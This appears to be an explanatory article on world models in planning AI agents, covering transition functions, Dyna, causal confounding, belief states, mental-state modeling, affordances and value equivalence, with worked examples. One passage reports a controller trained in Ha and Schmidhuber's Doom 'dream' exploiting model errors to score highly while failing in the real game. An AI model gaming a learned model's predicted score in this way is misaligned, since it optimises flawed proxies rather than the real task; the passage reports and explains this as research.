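# World models and the representation of possible futures in planning AI agents

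## What is a world model, and how does an agent plan with one?

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change, and especially how different actions would change them. An agent is anything that observes an environment and acts on it, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program, or a language model that operates a computer. An agent with a world model can compare courses of action before committing to one, which matters most when a real trial is expensive or could break a robot. The idea goes back at least to the psychology of the 1940s. Most of the current vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents use rewards to learn how to act.

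Some agents have an explicit world model, a separate trained component that predicts the next state. Others have at most an implicit one, which is predictive knowledge that is part of the action-picking network and can't be run on its own. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) organizes the subject around this division and begins with the explicit kind, which is the clearer starting point.

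### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a depot has a parcel to take to a customer's door. The ring road takes ten minutes and is always clear. An alley takes four minutes, but on three mornings in ten a parked van blocks it, and the robot cannot see the van from the depot. If it tries the alley on one of those mornings, it drives three minutes to the van, drives three minutes back, and then takes the ring road.

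A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to settle what can come next and how likely it is. Three states will do here: at the depot, at the van, at the door. An *action* is something the robot can choose to do, such as entering the alley. The *transition function*, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' from the current state s and the action a. For this robot P(door | depot, alley) = 0.7, P(van | depot, alley) = 0.3 and P(door | depot, ring road) = 1. (Strictly, the van's presence this morning is itself part of the state, and the robot cannot observe it. The 0.3 folds that ignorance into one number.)

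The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 20 points for a delivery and minus one point for every minute on the road. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the robot can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less, but the robot can ignore this on such short trips.

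The values are easiest to compute backwards. A robot that has just met the van still has thirteen minutes to drive before it earns its 20 points, so the value of that state is 20 − 13 = 7. Getting there took three minutes, so the value of the whole trip is 7 − 3 = 4.

| Route | What happens | Probability | Minutes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | Clear | 0.7 | 4 | 16 |
| Alley | Van in the way | 0.3 | 16 | 4 |
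| Ring road | Clear | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The alley therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.4, compared with 10 for the ring road. The robot should try the alley, even though that choice can lead to the worst possible trip.

The robot does not need to know the 0.3 precisely. If the van blocks the alley with probability p, the alley is worth 16 − 12p points, which is more than the ring road's 10 whenever p is below one half. Any estimate below one half therefore leads to the same choice. An estimate on the wrong side of one half loses points. A robot that assumes 0.3 when the truth is 0.6 takes the alley expecting 12.4 points per trip but averages 8.8, which is 1.2 fewer than it would have earned on the ring road.

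A real robot receives camera images instead of a label such as "depot". A neural network compresses the images into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, and the model then predicts the next vector. Applying the model to the present state and a first action, then to the predicted state and a second action, and so on, produces a chain of predicted states called a *rollout*. Oh uses "trajectory" only for the chain of states that an agent actually passes through.

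### The planning loop

An agent that plans with an explicit world model goes round a loop:

1. **Encode.** The agent turns its latest observation, together with what it has retained from earlier ones, into a latent state.
2. **Propose.** It draws up candidate actions, or sequences of them. With two routes it can list them all. With a steering wheel and a throttle it cannot, so a policy or random sampling supplies a manageable number.
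3. **Predict.** It runs the model on each candidate, one step at a time, and feeds each predicted state back in as the next input.
4. **Score.** It adds up the predicted rewards. Where the rollout stops before the task does, it adds an estimate of the last state's value to stand for everything beyond.
5. **Choose.** It picks the candidate with the highest score.
6. **Act.** It carries out the chosen action, often only the first of the planned sequence.
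7. **Observe.** It takes in what actually happened and returns to the first step.

Oh writes out the prediction step as a short algorithm. The system encodes the real observation once. Then, for each imagined step, the policy supplies an action, a recurrent component updates a running summary of the history, and a dynamics component draws the next latent state at random from a predicted distribution. Since the draw is random, two rollouts from the same start can differ, and averaging many of them gives an estimate of value. Ten thousand imagined trips down the alley, for example, would average close to 12.4. Oh also includes a decoder that turns each imagined state back into an image, but treats it as optional because an agent can score and choose among latent states without decoding them.

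Returning to step one limits how far prediction errors can build up. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so small mistakes grow along the chain. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. A robot that looks again every few meters starts each new rollout from a new observation instead of an earlier prediction.

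### Planning on the spot, practice in advance, and habit

In the loop above, the agent plans at the moment of decision. It calculates for its current choice and usually discards the result afterwards. A chess program that spends a minute on a move does this, but a robot arm that must react within milliseconds may not have time to plan this way.

The agent can instead use the model earlier, to practice. It takes many imagined trips, adjusts its policy after each, and later acts from the policy without looking ahead. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, a family of agent designs that alternate between learning from the real environment and learning from a learned model of it. In the simplest version, the agent takes a real step, updates its stored estimate of how good that step was, and records in a table what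 the step led to. It then replays some of the recorded steps and updates its estimates from those as well. In a standard demonstration, a maze of 47 squares, an agent without replay needs about 25 runs to find a near-optimal path, while an agent that replays 50 steps for every real one needs about three.

Without the table, the agent is *model-free*. It adjusts stored values, or a stored policy, from real outcomes alone. After a few hundred mornings, a model-free delivery robot would have stored two values, roughly 12.4 for the alley and 10 for the ring road, but no information about vans. A *model-based* agent stores the transition function, so it can recalculate the values.

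Both robots normally take the alley, but they respond differently when something changes. Suppose the customer starts refusing parcels that arrive after twelve minutes. A robot that meets the van can no longer deliver in time and has to carry the parcel home, so it spends six minutes on the road and earns nothing. The alley is now worth 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−6) = 9.4, less than the ring road's 10. The model-based robot can switch to the ring road on the first morning, because it only needs the new reward rule, and what it knows about the alley is still true. The model-free robot keeps using the alley until enough refused parcels have lowered its stored value for that route.

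Psychologists in the early 1980s found much the same split in rats. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate pellets. When the lever was returned, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never been followed by illness. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, though not every psychologist accepts it.

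Model-free learning is simpler and has no model that can be wrong. Model-based methods learn more from limited experience and adapt faster, but they inherit the model's mistakes. In practice the methods can overlap, because an agent can train a policy in imagined rollouts and then act from it as a stored habit. If the customer's rule changes, that agent has to practice again, but it can do so in imagination, where mistakes do little harm.

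### From tide predictors to learned dreams

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism thinks by using a "small-scale model" in its head of external reality and its own possible actions. The model lets it try out alternatives and choose the best before a situation arises. Craik described three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving other symbols from them, and translating the results back into events. His mechanical example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to combine oscillations of several frequencies into a curve of the water level. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but Craik required only that a model share the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. He added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

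Zidan and colleagues trace the term in neural-network research to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module called the "world model" learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Sutton used the same term for the learned part of Dyna. Most current work descends from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained agents on video games directly from the pixels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that paper as reviving a 28-year-old design with a new toolkit, and credits it as the first to make learning inside an imagined latent space work at scale on images.

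Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a latent vector z, which is 32 numbers long for a car-racing game and 64 for a scenario from the shooting game Doom. A recurrent memory network carries a running summary h from step to step and outputs a probability distribution over the next z, given the current z, the action and h. A controller then chooses an action using a single linear map from z and h. In the racing game, the controller has 867 adjustable numbers, compared with more than four million in the vision network.

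Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 drives by a car that steered at random, and trained the vision and memory networks on those recordings. A controller that received only z, which encodes the present frame, averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. A controller that also received h averaged 906, above the 900 at which the racing game counts as solved. The controller never rolls out a future. It steers directly from z and h, and h already carries information about what is likely to come next. So an agent can gain a lot from a predictive model without running the planning loop above.

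Ha and Schmidhuber went further in their Doom experiment and trained the controller entirely inside a "dream" generated by the memory network. The agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, and surviving 750 time steps counts as solving the task. The memory network predicted the agent's death as well as the next frame, so it could replace the game during training. In the real game, the best controller survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

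Their first attempts had gone wrong in an instructive way. The controller found movements that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. No such trick exists in the game. The remedy was to raise the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the game |
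|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored close to the maximum of 2,100 in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averages 210. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The same problem can arise whether an agent trains in the model beforehand or uses it to plan at the moment of decision, because any search for the highest predicted score will also find the places where the model's predictions are too high. Even at the best temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber's scores varied widely from run to run (a standard deviation of 556), and their task was simple enough for random play to show the model all of it. For harder environments, they expected to need repeated rounds in which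 a better agent reaches new situations and the model learns from them.

### Three things that share the name

By 2026 "world model" had come to cover much more than this. Zidan and colleagues still ask what counts as one, and report a narrow usage in reinforcement learning, where the term means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, and a far broader usage elsewhere. The delivery robot example illustrates three meanings that people often confuse. A *record of the present state* would be the robot's map, which shows the alley and perhaps the van. A *predictor of action outcomes* gives the probable result of entering the alley, and of taking the ring road instead. A *generator* produces a convincing video or 3D scene of a robot driving down an alley.

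*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, tries to clear up the confusion by classifying systems by what they output. *Renderers* output observations, mostly pixels for people to look at. *Simulators* output states with geometry and physics that programs can reliably compute with, and *planners* output actions. In its June report on the essay, Fortune (2026) noted that renderers are the most commercially viable of the three today but cannot be trusted to teach robots much. World Labs builds world models itself and calls simulation the linchpin, so its ranking of the three deserves some caution, but the classification itself is useful.

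World Labs' taxonomy has no separate category for models that predict the outcomes of actions. A simulator comes closest, when it responds to what the agent does. What World Labs calls a planner is closer to a whole agent, which may contain such a model or may act from habit. Renderers partly fit the description. Google's Genie 3, which World Labs classes as a renderer, is designed mainly for visual quality, but it generates each frame in response to a user's input, so its output depends on actions.

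Researchers who work on video and robots distinguish models by whether their predictions depend on actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates passive models, which predict from observations alone, from action-conditioned ones, which also receive a sequence of controls such as a car's intended path or a robot's commands. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) is stricter. It holds that generating plausible video is not enough to make a system a world model, and that a predicted future that looks right but does not follow from the action is of little use for control.

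From here on, "world model" means the part of a system that predicts the outcomes of actions, whatever form those predictions take. A direct way to check whether a system contains one is to change only the action in a given situation and compare how the prediction changes with how the real environment changes.

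## What must a model contain to predict the results of different actions?

To predict the results of different actions, a model must represent what those actions cause. Accurate statistics about which events tend to follow others are not enough, and can even make the worse of two actions look better.

### Effects of actions, not just correlations

Suppose a company trains a driving model on logs of human drivers. Half of all trips are icy. The drivers brake on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones, and they crash at these rates:

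| Road | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Dry | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose braking halves the risk of a crash on both icy and dry roads, but the driving logs don't record which roads were icy. In 10,000 trips, the drivers brake on 5,000, of which 4,500 are on ice, with 900 crashes, and 500 are on dry roads, with 5 crashes. They don't brake on the other 5,000, of which 500 are on ice, with 200 crashes, and 4,500 are on dry roads, with 90 crashes. The drivers therefore crash on 18.1% of the trips when they brake and 5.8% of the trips when they don't. Both figures describe the logs correctly, but a planner that used them to choose actions would never brake. It would crash on 21% of its trips, compared with about 12% for the human drivers.

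The error comes from weighting icy trips at 90%, their share of the trips on which drivers braked, which gives 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 18.1%. Braking does not cause ice, so if the planner brakes on every trip, half of its trips are still icy, and its crash rate is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 10.5%. If it never brakes, the rate is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 21%. In the usual notation, the misleading figure is P(crash | brake) and the useful one is P(crash | do(brake)), where do(a) marks an *intervention*, an action that the agent sets by choice rather than one that somebody merely observes. Ice is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

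The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Association* concerns how seeing one thing should change expectations about another. For example, an insurer who hears only that a driver braked should put the chance of a crash at 18.1%. *Intervention* concerns what will happen if someone acts. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so passively observed data alone cannot settle an interventional question, however much there is.

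Planning needs the level of intervention. It does not generally need counterfactuals, as one more driver shows. This driver braked on ice and crashed. Would the car have crashed anyway? The rates of 0.20 and 0.40 do not settle the matter. Perhaps braking only ever rescues cars, in which case the answer is yes. Or perhaps braking sends one car in five into a skid, and those are all cars that would otherwise have been fine, in which case the answer is no. A court would care about the difference. A planner need not, because braking on ice cuts the crash rate from 40% to 20% either way. (The same gap appears in proofs about what an agent's competence reveals: Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that interventional knowledge is recoverable from suitably competent behavior, while counterfactual knowledge in general is not.)

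A modeler can use logs to predict the effects of interventions in several ways. If the logs record the ice, the modeler can calculate the crash rate for a given action on each road surface, then average those rates, weighting each surface by how common it is overall. This is Pearl's adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), where x is the action, y is a crash, z is the road surface, and the sum runs over the values of z. The formula gives the right answer only if ice is the sole confounder, which the modeler cannot confirm from the data in this example and has to judge from knowledge of roads and drivers.

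An agent can also try actions for itself. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their racing model on recordings of a car that steered at random. Nothing about the track influenced the steering, so the recordings were free of this problem. Logs of skilled people seldom are. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the typical case, in which whoever made the past decisions could see something that the records leave out. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) find that conventional methods of fitting a model to such logs are inconsistent, meaning that they would not reach the right answer even with unlimited data. Their remedy uses proxies, which are recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden one. For example, outside temperature might serve as a proxy for ice.

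Video models used for planning depend on the same assumption. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate the video that follows a given scene and action. They state that its predictions match the effects of interventions only under standard conditions, such as the absence of hidden confounders. They also stress *support*, or how well the training data cover the actions that a planner might choose. The driving logs include 500 icy trips without braking, which are enough to estimate the 0.40. If the drivers had always braked on ice, the logs would have contained no such trips to reweight, and someone would have had to collect new data.

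The transition function P(s'|s,a) can obscure the difference between observing an action and choosing it. Both lead to the same prediction if s includes every relevant fact, such as the ice, but the predictions differ when s leaves out a confounder, and the planner then needs P(s'|s,do(a)).

### An agent's own action is not evidence about hidden facts

A planner trained on the driving logs could also mistake its own decision to brake for evidence of ice. Drivers in the logs who brake are usually on ice, so after deciding to brake, the planner could raise its estimate of ice from 50% to 90%. But it did not base its decision on seeing ice, so the decision provides no information about the road.

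*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a self-delusion and explains it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct as long as the expert is choosing. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses the model to choose a box. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. If the agent then conditions on that choice as though the expert had made it, the model predicts with certainty that the chosen box contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

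In the correct calculation, the agent updates its beliefs on what it sees after acting, and leaves out the probability that an expert would have acted that way. Writing θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that follows:

- treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

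Over repeated choices, the extra factor can overwhelm real evidence. Ortega and colleagues tried both calculations on a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the recorded expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the agent also counts its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies the odds by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Together, the two updates double the odds, so the agent becomes more confident in machine 3 after a loss. In one of their runs, the agent played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. Agents that treated their actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while agents that treated them as interventions ended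 up mostly on the best one in all three. Six runs are too few to measure how common the failure is.

Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it treats an action as something the agent sets, not as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues were more concerned about sequence models such as language models, which learn to continue records of human behavior and then receive their own output as part of the record. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. They expect the error to be small when observations reveal most of the hidden facts, and large when they are ambiguous.

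### Memory of what is out of sight

The delivery robot from the depot example cannot see the alley when it sets out. Suppose it finds the van blocking the alley at 9:00, takes the ring road, and is back at the depot by 9:20 with another parcel for the same address. Its camera shows the same view as every morning. If it predicts from the current image alone, it will again put the chance of a blocked alley at 0.3 and drive back to the van.

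The robot needs a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, given everything it has observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is the standard reference on planning with belief states. The agent updates its belief b in two steps. It first uses the transition function to predict how the situation has changed, and then corrects that prediction using the latest observation o:

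b'(s') = P(o | s') × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the states s that the agent might have been in. The final division makes the probabilities add up to one.

At 9:00 the robot is certain that the van is there. Suppose a van stays for another 20 minutes with probability 0.75. By 9:20 the robot's belief that the alley is blocked has fallen to 0.75, so the alley is worth 16 − 12 × 0.75 = 7 points, less than the ring road's 10. Then a street sensor reports that the alley is clear. The sensor reports "clear" 90% of the time when the alley is clear and 20% of the time when it is blocked.

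| | Van there | Alley clear |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a "clear" report | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Belief after the report | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last row is the row above it divided by its total, 0.375. At 0.40 the alley is worth 11.2 points, and the robot should take it. If the robot stays at the depot and receives no new information, its belief that the alley is blocked changes only with time. With a 10% chance that a new van arrives at a clear alley in any 20 minutes, the belief falls to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 after the next 20 minutes and eventually levels off near 0.29, about where the robot started. An old sighting should lose its influence in this way.

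A belief state summarizes the whole history, keeping only what is needed to predict what comes next. The robot can discard the time it met the van and the number of reports it has received, as long as it keeps the probability of 0.40.

This approach requires a list of possible hidden situations, such as "van there" and "alley clear". *Predictive state representations* don't need one. They define a state by its predictions for *tests*, where a test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. Each cell contains the probability that, after that history, the test's observations will appear if the agent carries out its actions. The table has infinitely many rows and columns, but often a few columns determine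 all the others. The tests in those columns are called *core tests*, and the agent only has to remember its predictions for them.

Two core tests are enough for the robot: "enter the alley and meet a van" and "enter the alley and get through". At 9:20 their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of these two probabilities. For example, the chance that the sensor reports "clear" is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.375. To update a core test, the robot divides the probability that the new observation occurs and the test then succeeds by the probability of the observation. After a "clear" report, the chance of meeting a van is 0.15 ÷ 0.375 = 0.40, the same result as before, and the robot reaches it without ever needing a variable that stands for the van.

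*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) justifies this approach by arguing that someone who knows the expected results of every possible test knows everything there is to know about the state. Singh and colleagues prove that the approach is also more general than tracking beliefs over a finite list of hidden situations. Some systems need only three core tests, but no such list can reproduce their behavior. An agent can therefore hold all the memory it needs in a form that doesn't match any list of objects a person would write down.

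### Several possible outcomes, not their average

Suppose a pedestrian in the robot's path is about to step one meter to the left or one meter to the right, with equal probability. If a model must output a single position and is scored by squared error, its best prediction is that the pedestrian will stay in the middle. This is always off by one meter, for an average squared error of 1. Predicting "right" is exact half the time and off by two meters the other half, for an average of 2. The best-scoring prediction is therefore a position where the pedestrian never ends up. A planner that relies on it will treat both sides as free and steer to one of them, where the pedestrian will be half the time.

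Planning with the average outcome gives the right value when the score changes in proportion to the outcome, but it can give the wrong value otherwise. The alley takes either 4 or 16 minutes, with an average of 7.6. If each minute subtracts one point, the average gives the right value, 20 − 7.6 = 12.4. But under the earlier rule, the customer refuses parcels after twelve minutes. A robot that plans with the average still values the alley at 12.4, because 7.6 minutes is within the limit. However, a robot that meets the van has to turn round and take the parcel home, which uses six minutes and earns nothing. The alley's real value is therefore 9.4, and the ring road is better.

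A model needs to represent distinct outcomes and their probabilities. Singh and colleagues define a controlled system as a probability distribution over all possible futures, conditional on the actions put into it. The probabilities also have to apply to whole outcomes. Suppose a trip takes sixteen minutes when there is a van and less time otherwise. A model might correctly assign a probability of 0.3 to the van and 0.3 to the sixteen-minute trip, but if it drew the two independently, 42% of its rollouts would be impossible, with either a van and a short trip or no van and a long one.

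### The agent's own later choices

An agent can't judge a first step without predicting what it will do afterwards. The robot valued the alley at 12.4 points by assuming that it would turn back on meeting the van. If it would instead wait half an hour for the van to leave, that trip would take 34 minutes and score −14, lowering the alley's value to 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−14) = 7. The robot should then take the ring road, even though the streets and vans are the same. An agent whose imagined rollouts use a better policy than the one it will follow will overrate risky first steps.

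Those later choices can also depend on what the agent learns in between. At 9:20, before the sensor has reported, the robot's best option is the ring road, at 10 points. If the robot waits for the report, there is a 0.375 probability that it will be "clear", in which case the robot will take the alley for an expected 11.2 points. Otherwise it will take the ring road for 10. Before any deduction for the delay, its expected score is 0.375 × 11.2 + 0.625 × 10 = 10.45, so the report is worth 0.45 points, or a wait of up to 27 seconds. A planner that only compares fixed sequences of actions would never wait, because "wait, then alley" and "wait, then ring road" both score less than leaving at once by the ring road. Waiting helps only because the robot can choose its route after seeing the report.

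### Other people's beliefs and aims

Pedestrians and other drivers act on what they believe and want, so an agent among people has to predict more than physical movement. The August 2026 reports about "mental world modeling" concern *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026), a paper posted on 29 July. The term was already in use by January, when the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) credited an earlier formal definition to Fung and colleagues.

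In Fei and Zhao's opening example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only objects will predict that she goes to the cabinet, while a model that also tracks her belief will predict that she looks where she left the mug. They argue more generally that if the same physical scene can occur with two different states of mind, and people in those states act differently, a model that represents only the physical scene must make the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one. Fei and Zhao therefore split the state into a physical part and a mental part, each of which influences how the other changes.

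To test the idea, they assembled 448 short scenes in text, images or video. For each one, a language model had to pick a character's most likely next action from six options. In the full method, the language model writes out the physical and mental state, works out what the character can perceive, simulates the result of each option, and scores the results. The figures below are averages over eight language models, on a scale (F1) where 100 is perfect:

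| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Six reasoned answers, majority vote | 77.9 |
| Full method | 87.9 |
| Full method without the mental part | 75.8 |
| Full method without the physical part | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental part lowers the score by 12.1 points, and removing the physical part lowers it by 16.5. With one of OpenAI's models, the gain over a direct answer was largest for scenes about relations between people (26.4 points) and smallest for scenes about objects and resources (14.0), as the theory predicts.

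Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting human decisions requires explicit mental modeling. Their short argument shows that a predictor needs information about minds whenever minds affect the outcome. The experiment is weaker evidence that this information must be explicit. The majority vote, which doesn't involve writing down mental states, still scores 77.9, slightly more than the full method without its mental part. Language models evidently infer a good deal about the characters' minds from the story alone, and writing it out improves their predictions further.

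A model can also mistake other agents' choices for fixed rules of the environment. Suppose that in every recorded trip through a junction, the other cars give way. A model trained on these recordings may learn that entering a junction makes other cars stop, and fail when it meets a driver who doesn't yield. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats this as another case of confounding, with the other agents' strategies as the hidden cause. It proposes deliberately varying the demonstrators' behavior during recording, so that the model can separate the environment's dynamics from the agents' intentions. Stronger variation reduced errors in judging policies unlike those in the recordings, by up to a factor of about a hundred when the other agents were adversarial.

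Not every agent needs all this. Fei and Zhao point out that a controller can close a robot's fingers around a cup without a model of minds, but a household assistant needs one to decide whether someone would want to be handed the cup.

### Outcomes that the agent can score, at a useful time scale

An agent has to score predicted outcomes to choose between them, so the predictions must include whatever the score depends on. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model had to predict the agent's death because the goal was survival. A model of the delivery robot's trips would be useless under the twelve-minute rule if it predicted every shop window but not the arrival time.

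Kim and colleagues show that the visual quality of a model's predictions can be a poor guide to their usefulness for planning. In one task, a planner had to move the red tip of a simulated robot arm to a target. One model generated a sharp video in which the tip reached the target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. Another model generated a blurred arm but put the tip in the right place, and the planner chose the best action available. Across their tasks, video quality did not identify the good decisions. A check based on the model's estimated error and on the support in its training data did much better. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed this check had an average regret (the shortfall from the best possible choice) of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. A model can even discard everything except what it needs to calculate values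 correctly and still be *value-equivalent* to the real environment.

The time scale of the predictions also matters. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second needs 500 of them for a ten-second movement, and a model that predicts the result of each command could make an error in any of the 500 predictions. The model could instead predict the result of the whole movement, such as "pick up the orange block", in one step. But steps can also be too long. A delivery model that goes from the depot to the door in one step has no state in which the robot is at the van, so the robot can't plan to turn back there.

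Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, use these longer actions and ask which of them a model needs to cover. For each action, they define an *intent*, the probability distribution over courses of events that the agent means to bring about. The action is an *affordance* in a given state if what happens there is close enough to the intent, by a chosen measure of distance. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the agent's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. A *partial model* makes predictions only for the affordances.

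Using affordances to rule out actions can greatly shorten the search for a plan, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions and the agent tries sequences at random. With 20 actions to choose from at each step, it needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. If affordances narrow the choice to five actions per step, it needs an average of 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts.

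Khetarpal and colleagues tested this on a simulated table, where a robot had to move colored blocks close to each other. A language model predicted the result of each action. In the partial version, it also first listed which actions were possible. The planner could run only four simulated searches per decision:

| Three blocks | Search score | Searches needed | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
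| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 |
| Partial model, correct affordances supplied | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 |

The planner never found a rewarding state with the full model but usually did with the partial one, although listing the affordances took as many calls as the shorter search saved. The partial model kept its advantage with five blocks, where the robot earned an average reward of 1.56 by acting on its plans, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84. These averages cover only four runs, and the full model would presumably have caught up to some extent with a larger search budget. Still, they support the point that a planner can do better with a model that covers less.

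The main danger is a wrong list of affordances. If the list omits an action that the task requires, no amount of searching will find the solution. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but faulty affordances, and it failed badly. They remedy this by giving the excluded actions a small share of the attempts. In the example with 20 actions, if the five listed actions can solve the task, a 10% share raises the average number of attempts from 3,125 to about 5,300. If the task needs one unlisted action, the average is about 143,000, still far fewer than 3.2 million. The right share depends on the task, but Khetarpal and colleagues prove that a planner can adapt it automatically. For five-step plans, a planner that does so needs at most about 35 times as many attempts as it would with the ideal share.

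## What can a model leave out, and what does that cost?

A model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the values an agent calculates with it. The resulting model is smaller and easier to learn than a complete one, but it may fail when the goal changes or when the agent considers plans unlike those in the training data. Planning makes this worse, because a search for the best-looking plan tends to find plans whose value the model overestimates.

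### Wallpaper that doesn't matter

Suppose a robot has to leave a corridor of three rooms. It walks one room per minute, loses a point each minute, and earns 10 points when it gets out. Every minute, the electronic wallpaper turns red or blue at random. A complete model needs six states, one for each combination of room and color, while a model without the color needs only three.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether such a model is good enough. It uses the *Bellman operator* of a policy π, which looks one step ahead:

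T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s')]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, r is the reward for the next step, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over the policy's actions and the possible next states s'. When γ is below one, applying the operator repeatedly converges on the policy's true values from any starting v. A model has its own version of the operator, which uses predicted rewards and states instead of real ones. The model is *value-equivalent* to the environment if the two versions give the same result for every policy in a chosen set of policies and every function in a chosen set of functions.

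Under the policy of always walking towards the exit, without discounting, the rooms are worth 7, 8 and 9 points, whatever their color. For the middle room, the calculation with color is −1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 8, because the last room is equally likely to be red or blue when the robot gets there. Without color, it is −1 + 9 = 8. The two calculations also give the same value for the other rooms, and for any other policy that ignores the wallpaper.

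A model that predicted permanently red wallpaper would pass this test too. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in a follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence*, that a model can assign any dynamics to features like the wallpaper without harming the plans. To rule out the permanently red model, the test would need another function, such as one that assigns 1 to blue rooms and 0 to red ones. With that function, the true operator gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the middle room, while the model's gives −1.

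Each added function makes the test stricter, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes. The 2020 paper also bounds how many of a model's numbers remain free as functions are added. With 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. If the model has to be right about ten independent functions for every action, at most 36,000 remain free, and with 100 independent functions, none do.

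Value equivalence is attractive mainly because it lets a small model use its limited capacity for what matters. A model trained in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, may waste capacity on the wallpaper and get the exit wrong. Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on small tasks such as crossing four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when the models were very small.

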